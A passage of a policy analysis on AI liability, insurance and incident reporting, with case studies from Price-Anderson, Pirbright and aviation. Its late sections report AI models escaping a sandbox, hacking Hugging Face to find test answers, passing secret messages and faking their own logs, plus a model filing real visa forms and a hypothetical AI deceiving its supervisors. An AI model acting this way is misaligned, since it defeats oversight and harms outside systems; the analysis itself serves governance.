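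Managers may fear bankruptcy more than this arithmetic implies. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several factors that encourage risk-taking, including races for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. Shavell's result probably understates the problem in a young industry where all three are present.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

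A company like the one in the example will not choose to insure itself fully. A fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million a year, but without insurance the company's own expected loss is only $10 million a year. Nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people, so a government might make the insurance compulsory.

If the insurer can confirm that the company has taken the precaution, it can cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million, and the company will spend $20 million on the precaution to get the discount. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium is the same either way, so the company saves $20 million by doing nothing, and its own assets are no longer at risk. Economists call this weakening of care *moral hazard*. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes no care if its insurer cannot observe its care, so compulsory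 insurance can be worse than no insurance.

Shavell expected insurers to be good at checking physical devices but bad at checking behaviour, such as how thoroughly a utility trains its reactor operators. An insurer could easily have confirmed that the Bhopal plant had a refrigeration unit, but would have needed frequent visits or an honest informant to learn that managers had switched it off.

Insurers have sometimes made industries safer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and that American states and cities still base their laws on its codes. Car insurers paid for the institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. But those insurers could soon see which precautions reduced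 claims because buildings burn and cars crash every day, whereas an insurer of catastrophes may wait decades for its first claim.

Trout nonetheless argues that insurance can do the most good against catastrophes, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already discipline companies for smaller failures. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The paper also describes insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to tick boxes. It therefore proposes requiring only a few major frontier AI developers to buy cover, and only for catastrophes, ideally from a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Developers could not use "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. Having a single insurer would prevent competitors from undercutting it with laxer terms, but also from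 exposing its mistakes.

Any such insurance scheme needs liability behind it, because an insurer has little reason to check on a company that nobody can successfully sue. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurance alone would not be enough.

A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. In the example, $40 billion would be enough to make the company buy the precaution, and there would be no moral hazard because the company's own money would still be at risk. Shavell objects that the rule shuts out companies that could pay for the risk they create. A chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 even though an accident could cause several million dollars of harm. A requirement of $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily afford the $100,000. Shavell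 again found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that asset rules can keep out companies that ought to be allowed in.

For a technology that can kill thousands of people, keeping small companies out may be part of the rule's purpose. The rule's weakness here is that no company has enough assets to cover the worst cases. A rich company can also limit its liability by moving dangerous work into a poor subsidiary, unless the law makes the parent liable too. Shavell considers this a useful remedy if the parent can control what the subsidiary does.

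### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has tried compulsory insurance on a large scale. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cover the public's claims after an accident at a commercial nuclear plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the act encouraged private investment by capping the amount each plant's owner could owe. The Congressional Research Service gives the amounts for each layer of coverage (CRS 2025).

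| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened, in return for yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, after the accident | $158.0 million per reactor, about $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | A further 5 percent, about $0.75 billion in all |
| Above the cap | No one automatically; Congress can vote further relief | No fixed amount |

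The first two layers provide about $15.5 billion, and the surcharge raises the total to a little over $16 billion. The private layer rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, and the retrospective premiums are adjusted for inflation every five years.

In the second layer, all owners pay the same amount per reactor, whoever had the accident. The owner of the reactor that failed therefore pays only one ninety-fifth of the layer for that reactor, which weakens its incentive to take care, though it also loses an expensive power plant. Every other owner could owe up to $158 million per reactor if a badly run plant has an accident, so each has a reason to watch how its competitors run their plants.

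Critics call the act a subsidy because the public carries the risk above the cap and the industry pays nothing for it. Defenders reply that nuclear companies fund all the guaranteed layers themselves. They add that few plant owners could pay $16 billion alone, so victims can collect more under the act than from a bankrupt utility.

The cap is a subsidy in the economist's sense, since it relieves owners of a cost they would otherwise face. Its value depends on the chance of an enormous accident. If an accident caused $100 billion in harm, about $84 billion would be above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million per reactor per year, free cover for that excess is worth about $84,000 a year to each reactor. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is worth about $8.4 million. But many owners could not pay the excess even without the cap, and bankruptcy would limit their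 losses, so the cap changes their incentives much less than these figures suggest.

### Rules instead of damages

Nuclear plants also need licences and have to obey detailed safety rules. A regulator that knew about the $20 million precaution in the earlier example could order it, whatever the company's assets. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

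Liability is attractive when companies understand the risk better than the government does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation is more attractive when companies could not pay for the harm, or when they might never be sued because victims cannot trace its cause. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, since courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit every company.

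The strongest argument against relying on liability to prevent catastrophes is usually that the company responsible could not pay for the damage. The cause can also be very hard to trace, as the argument over the origin of Covid-19 shows. Liability still has an advantage where a technology is new and its developers understand it better than regulators do. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both is generally an improvement. Regulators lack information and companies may escape paying, so each tool partly makes up for the other's weakness.

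Both tools assume that someone is clearly responsible for the dangerous part. When nobody is, that part can fail, as a drain in southern England did when it leaked in 2007.

### Pirbright, 2007

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. Two organisations worked with the live virus on a shared site there. The Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded laboratory, used small quantities. Merial, a vaccine company renting part of the site from the institute, had just grown two batches of 6,000 litres each. Both treated their liquid waste with disinfectant and sent it through shared pipes to a final treatment plant, which the institute ran.

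Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, concluded that the virus most likely escaped from the drainage pipes, although no one proved it. Even if Merial's disinfectant had destroyed 99.99 percent of the virus left in the waste, about a billion infectious units would have entered the drain. Surveyors found misaligned joints and tree roots in the pipes. Heavy rain or an overflowing manhole could then have brought the virus to the surface, and lorries from a building project may have carried contaminated mud past the farms. A separate HSE investigation also found a leak from the drains likely.

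The institute, Merial, the agriculture ministry (Defra) and the research council that owned the site knew about the condition of the pipes and had been exchanging letters about replacing them since 2003. They made slow progress because they disagreed about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility. Plans to rebuild the whole site gave them another reason to wait. Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was going down the drain, but the institute's biological safety officer did not know this.

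The UK government's *Foot and Mouth Review 2007* found that Defra's inspector knew about the problem with the pipes leading to the final treatment plant but trusted the plant to kill the virus. The plant could not treat what leaked out before reaching it. Defra regulated the Pirbright laboratory while also buying its services, and was its largest source of income. The review attributed the decline in standards to weaknesses in the whole system rather than to one person's failure.

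The earlier arithmetic helps explain the delay. If four parties each expect to bear a quarter of any loss, none will pay for a repair alone unless it would prevent expected losses of at least four times its cost. Each also has a reason to wait in case one of the others pays. Fines added little incentive to hurry, since the maximum for breaching a licence to handle the virus was £5,000. The outbreak reached eight farms, led to the slaughter of 2,160 animals and cost Defra and its animal health agency about £47 million.

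Fourteen farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra. According to the judge's later ruling on costs, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors* (Tugendhat, 2009), lawyers for the institute and Merial wrote that each defendant thought any liability belonged to one of the others. The two organisations eventually paid in full the claims of the seven farmers whose animals had been culled, without admitting liability (Tugendhat, 2009). The court dismissed the claims of the other seven, who had not lost animals to the cull. According to a legal summary (Mondaq, 2009), the judge held that the defendants had no duty to protect these farmers from purely financial losses, partly because such a duty might expose defendants to an unlimited number of claims.

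The institute and Merial had earlier offered to pay the first group "on a joint and several basis", which means that a victim can collect the full amount from either party. Victims therefore don't have to work out who was at fault. If the parties expect this arrangement, it also makes each consider the whole loss when deciding about a repair, although each can still hope that the other will pay for it.

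Losing its licence had a faster effect on Merial. The government withdrew the licence in August 2007 and set conditions for returning it. After four years of letters, both organisations made the required changes in three months, by early November. But on 19 November a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the drains again, though this time the drains contained it. The institute said nobody had told it that Merial had restarted production, even though the new licence required the two to agree on how to share information. The government suspended the licence on 20 November and did not restore it until February 2008.

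### Weil's punitive damages for AI

The losses at Pirbright were small enough for the defendants to pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) addresses harms that no company could pay for and no insurer would cover. A court could not collect damages after such a catastrophe, and the worst ones might destroy the courts themselves. Weil therefore wants companies to pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

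In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans and the other AI system supervising it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. In the resulting lawsuit, the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 participants, this gives each $20 million in *punitive damages*, money awarded on top of compensation to deter. A developer that expects such verdicts has a reason to worry about the catastrophe before deploying the system.

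*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's full law review article, adds strict liability and compulsory insurance as supporting measures. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done. The amount of insurance required would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and developers could not deploy a system that no insurer would cover.

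American law would have to change considerably. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to grant awards many times larger than the compensation. In this example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil also acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and considers legislatures more likely than courts to make the change.

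Another difficulty is that the award depends on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the jury had put it at 0.02 percent, the award would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion, and nobody can yet measure such chances to within a factor of ten. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, and with less information, since the jury has seen how the system failed. Weil is right that regulation doesn't avoid the problem, but a jury has to decide the full amount, while a regulator considering whether to require a $20 million precaution needs to know only whether it prevents more than $20 million of expected harm.

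Weil agrees that the scheme works poorly if smaller accidents, or "warning shots", are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. An award of $2 billion reflects the whole risk only if every deployment of this kind leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, a developer expects to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm, so the incentive is much weaker. Courts could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but a company with $10 billion could not pay it, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

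Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is the right condition in principle, but the jury would also have to estimate that reduction.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* raises the more basic objection that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing unfamiliar risks, much as fear of blame discourages workers from reporting near misses. A developer that finds a danger may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. This matters more for AI than for chemicals, because society depends on AI developers to discover many of the risks. Strict liability might lessen the problem, since victims would no longer need to prove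 what the developer knew. Weil's punitive damages would bring it back, because internal estimates of catastrophic risk would be the most valuable evidence at trial.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the basis of AI liability, but would let a victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had also given tort law a supporting role, and worried that strict liability might hold back useful innovation. Weil would rather pay for AI's wider benefits through grants and tax credits than let developers impose risks on others for free.

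The cost of compensation is another argument against strict liability. In an abstract on LexBlog, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance. Strict liability would insure much of their harm a second time, and customers would pay for it through higher prices. This applies mainly to everyday injuries, since nobody has health insurance that would cover a catastrophe.

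*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose to be certified by private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, should be legally protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models. This protection could attract developers to a voluntary scheme, but it would replace a financial incentive to prevent misuse with reliance on certification, which failed to prevent the collapse of the certified dam at Brumadinho.

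Weil's proposal is most convincing as an addition to regulation, for risks that are likely to be preceded by warning signs and for developers rich enough to pay the damages. Weil wants liability to play the central role but accepts that it cannot deal with every danger. For example, if one company's progress pushes a competitor into recklessness, no court will make the first company pay for the competitor's accident.

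### AI liability and insurance in late 2026

No legislature has adopted anything close to Weil's full scheme. In the United States, liability is still governed mostly by ordinary tort law, and according to Ramakrishnan, courts are only now deciding the first large group of cases about general-purpose models. Several concern suicides that families blame on chatbots. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

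California's main frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, mostly avoids liability. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that focused on it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but limits financial penalties to $1 million. A penalty of that size cannot make a company take a $20 million precaution, even if the state detects every violation. The European Commission has also retreated from liability, withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

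Insurers are also pulling back from covering AI. CSIS reports that by April 2026 American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Most existing policies were written without AI in mind and probably still cover it, so the exclusions will take effect gradually as companies renew. A few specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover, but for at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds.

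The refusal makes sense for insurers. CSIS says that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers use, how they use them, or whether the promised safeguards exist. In Shavell's model, insurance weakens care under these conditions. One faulty AI model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, so insurers could not spread the risk in the usual way. Withdrawing cover avoids moral hazard because companies then bear their own risks. But a judgment-proof company ignores the part of the harm it cannot pay for, and without cover it has no insurer to ask about that harm.

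CSIS recommends licensing independent organisations to verify safeguards, which would give insurers a basis for their prices. For the largest losses, it wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Weil opposes that model for AI, arguing that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to do this for AI systems of any capability. Weil therefore wants developers to keep as much of the risk as possible.

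Weil's objection is stronger for richer companies. A cap of $16 billion would remove much of the incentive for a technology giant with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. For a start-up with $1 billion, the cap would change almost nothing, and the compulsory layers beneath it would provide money for victims who could otherwise collect very little.

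## Disclosure and incident reporting

Better disclosure would help the insurers now withdrawing from AI, and it would have helped the hospitals at Bhopal, but an insurer and a hospital need very different information. People use the word "transparency" for at least four arrangements:

| What someone discloses | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard, to the people living near it | Residents, fire services, hospitals | Plan an evacuation, prepare treatments, oppose a permit, move away |
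| A safety plan, to the public | Anyone, including journalists, investors and competitors | Criticise it, compare it with other companies' plans, notice when the company breaks it |
| An incident, to a regulator | A government agency | Investigate, warn others, order changes, impose a penalty |
| A near miss, in confidence | A body with no power to punish | Look for patterns across many reports and warn the whole industry |

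The United States adopted a law of the first type after Bhopal. Since 1986, chemical plants have had to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous substances they hold. Neighbours still cannot fix faults at the plant, and some of the information could help an attacker, but they know which hazards might force them to evacuate.

People tend to be less candid as their audience grows. A plant manager may tell the whole town that the site stores a toxic gas, but a worker who left a valve open will probably not tell the town and may not even tell the manager. Confidential reporting is meant to encourage such workers to report their mistakes, and American aviation has used it for half a century.

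### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash investigation, which revealed how little safety information people in aviation shared.

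The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. But the FAA can also suspend a pilot's licence, which makes it an uncomfortable place to send a confession. In August it agreed that NASA, the space agency, would receive and analyse the reports instead. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now works:

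1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form and sends it to NASA. One strip of the form identifies the reporter.
2. NASA staff screen the report. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. These reports keep their identifying details.
3. For all other reports, the staff contact the reporter if they need to know more. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it without keeping a copy.
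4. They delete everything else that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report. NASA (2021) includes companies in this. If the hazard is urgent, they promptly send the anonymous version to the FAA and others who need it.
5. NASA publishes its findings for the public, the industry and the FAA.

NASA collects aviation safety reports, which the FAA will not request. FAA regulations also forbid the agency to use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. In 2021 the FAA stated that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

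The FAA may still discover a mistake in some other way. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude, reports it to NASA that night, and later learns that air traffic control had noticed. The FAA can record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of the following hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
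- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot noticed it or should have.

The stamped strip is the proof. AOPA says that pilots often file reports in order to get this waiver.

### Punishment, immunity and just culture

The waiver matters because punishment discourages honest reporting. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000, and the FAA has a 10 percent chance of discovering the mistake on its own. A pilot who stays silent then faces an expected cost of $2,000. If the FAA punished everyone who confessed, reporting would cost the pilot the full $20,000, while nearly all of the benefit would go to strangers on other flights. With the waiver, reporting costs nothing and removes the $2,000 expected cost.

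More generally, if the penalty is L and the chance of discovery is q, a pilot who stays silent loses qL on average. Reporting leaves the pilot worse off than this by (1 − q)L if the regulator punishes every confession, and better off by qL if it grants a waiver. The waiver therefore gives pilots a selfish reason to report only because the FAA catches and punishes some of those who stay silent.

The usual objection is that immunity can shield misconduct. A careless pilot could file a report after every lapse and use the strips to avoid penalties. The five-year condition limits this, but only after the FAA has caught the pilot once. Anonymity also prevents NASA from spotting the pattern, because once it has returned the strips, it no longer knows that twenty reports came from one person. The danger is greater with companies, because a manager could report a hazard that the company had created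 to save money and then claim immunity for it.

Safety specialists use the term *just culture* for rules meant to keep reports coming without excusing everything. A 2014 European Union aviation regulation gives a standard definition: front-line staff should not be punished for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. A common test is whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing the worker leaves in place the conditions that could lead the next one to make the same mistake.

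The American waiver is stricter than this. It excludes every accident, however innocent the mistake, which does little harm to learning because crash investigators will examine the event anyway. It also excludes every deliberate violation, which is harder to defend. Suppose a worker at Bhopal had knowingly washed out a pipe without a slip blind because the shift had no maintenance crew to fit one. The waiver would exclude this worker, even though few reports could have been more useful to the company. The colleague test would probably protect the worker.

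Employers have an interest in calling a worker reckless. After one worker died, for example, Union Carbide blamed him for misusing his air mask. An outside body would be fairer in deciding whether a worker was reckless.

Immunity is most useful when only the person reporting knows what happened, as with a pilot's momentary confusion. The case for it is weaker when managers cut maintenance, because inspectors can usually find a record of the decision in budgets and work orders.

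### Why report counts mislead

Suppose a laboratory has 40 spills in a year and its staff report 10 of them, or 25 percent. A new director promises not to punish honest mistakes and improves the equipment. The next year there are 30 spills, and the staff report 24 of them, or 80 percent. Reports have more than doubled while spills have fallen by a quarter. An inspector who looked only at the reports would wrongly conclude that the laboratory had become less safe, and a director whose bonus depended on fewer reports could earn it by making staff afraid to report.

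A second source of information can help estimate the true number. Suppose sensors detect 15 spills in the second year, and the staff reported 12 of them, or 80 percent. If the staff reported the same share of the spills the sensors missed, the total is their 24 reports divided by 0.8, or 30 spills. This works only if the two sources are independent. If both tend to miss small spills, the estimate will be too low.

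This is hard to do with ASRS because anonymous reports are difficult to match to particular flights. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article on the scheme, warns that people commonly treat its data as statistically valid when they are not. The reports are much more useful for showing that a danger exists and how it arises. A single report can be enough for that, as the United crew's would have been if TWA's pilots had seen it.

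### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required frontier AI developers to undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its approach became the basis of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, waiting for better evidence about AI risks could leave society exposed, but acting too early could entrench bad rules. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose information that officials can use to check their claims.

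The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

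When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

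Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to that office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
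- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Only the last of these categories can include a near miss. If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the theft would not be reportable under the first category until someone was hurt. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, but it offers no immunity in return for any report.

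SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

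The law's weak point is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but that is little help to an engineer who sees a danger that involves no violation. People outside the safety team often know about a hazard, as they did at Pirbright.

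### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already have. This would help states that lack the staff or legal power to collect such reports themselves.

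Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The main difference is that Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, while California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

New York's shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the legal definition, and the developer is the first to decide whether one does. An Illinois auditor could in principle check a company's records for incidents it should have reported, which would make discovery more likely, as air traffic control does for pilots. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments still disagree about definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation. These details also determine which incidents must be reported.

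### The first year of SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts the company's explanation. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

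The state said SB 53 did not require a report of the hack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The answer is less obvious under the fourth category, which requires no injury. It excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Mission Local also reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. The behaviour must also have shown a "materially increased catastrophic risk". That is a matter of judgement, and a company that would rather not report can easily decide that it did not.

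*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Near-miss schemes exist to collect harmless failures like this one, because a model that mistakes a live system for a practice one could next make the same mistake with a bank or a power grid.

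*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies whose models caused them or whose systems the models entered. Voluntary investigations can also be limited. Mission Local reports that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

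The European Union also has a reporting duty, and OpenAI notified EU officials about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), adds that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about what the duty covers.

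Nobody outside the government can tell how many reports California has received. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services will not produce its first anonymised summary before January 2027. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low number in the first summary could mean that the models are safe, that the definition of an incident is narrow or that companies are not reporting incidents.

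*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The first year is consistent with that view, since few legislators in 2025 would have written a rule about models filing visa applications. But the law was meant to produce evidence about AI risks, and it did not require a report of the year's most informative incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

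GovAI recommends extending the duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules about which data developers must preserve, and trials of a "safe harbour", or legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. The case for a safe harbour resembles the case for the pilots' waiver, but regulators have no equivalent of air traffic control to detect incidents inside an AI company. A developer whose models misbehave only within its own network runs little risk by staying silent, so it gains little from legal protection. Auditors and protected whistleblowers would make the safe harbour more attractive by making silence riskier.

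A safe harbour would also need limits like those in just culture. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that OpenAI seems to have carried on as usual after seeing warning signs. If that is true, immunity for what followed would be hard to justify.

The White House's AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and Hoefer reports that it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Federal guidance on handling incidents during training remains voluntary. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. These recommendations are not yet law. A California bill ordinarily takes effect the January after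 it passes, unless two-thirds of the legislature agree that it is urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

Wider reporting by the largest developers would still miss some dangers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available AI models, running locally, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. If such a worm escaped, there might be no frontier developer to report it.

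### Plans too vague to check

A different objection to the published frameworks is that a plan can satisfy SB 53 without containing anything that an outsider could prove false. The law requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but mostly leaves the substance to them. An analysis for the California Assembly called an earlier draft's provision on shutting down models "a disclosure requirement only", meaning that developers did not have to be able to shut a model down.

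The law may even encourage vagueness, because it penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. Anyone can check whether a developer has kept a promise to give outside testers at least four weeks with every new model. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend promising to involve them "where appropriate" instead, because the developer can hardly ever breach that wording.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured safety claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of this may show only that the model learned during training to do well on the test. Even a developer that sincerely wanted to publish a precise plan would therefore struggle to write one for the most serious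 risks.

Nobody can yet tell from reading a company's plan whether it would prevent a catastrophe, but published plans are still useful for holding companies to their promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines. The institute could notice this because the companies had made those promises in public.

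California could make the plans easier to check without deciding how much risk is acceptable. It could require each commitment to state what the developer will measure, which result will trigger action, and what the developer will do in response and by when. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The governor's November recommendations go further and would have the state set baseline standards for every AI company. This would prevent developers from choosing promises that are easy to keep, but the state would have to know what to demand, and many of the people best able to advise it work for the developers.

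## Safety standards agreed within an industry or profession

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, biologists and AI developers have all written safety rules for themselves. The effects have varied widely. Members of one programme cut pollution no faster than other firms, while another programme helped to force out a utility's management.

### Designs, results and processes

A *design standard* specifies how equipment should be built. Union Carbide's rule that pipes carrying methyl isocyanate should be stainless steel is an example. An inspector can check such a rule in minutes, but it helps only if engineers already know which design is safe, and it can rule out a better design invented later.

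A *performance standard*, such as Gujarat's limit on particles in smoke, sets the required result but not the method. It can still apply after equipment changes, if someone can measure the result. Nobody can directly measure the chance of a rare disaster, so engineers often rely on a calculated result, such as the safety factor of 1.3 that experts recommended to Vale.

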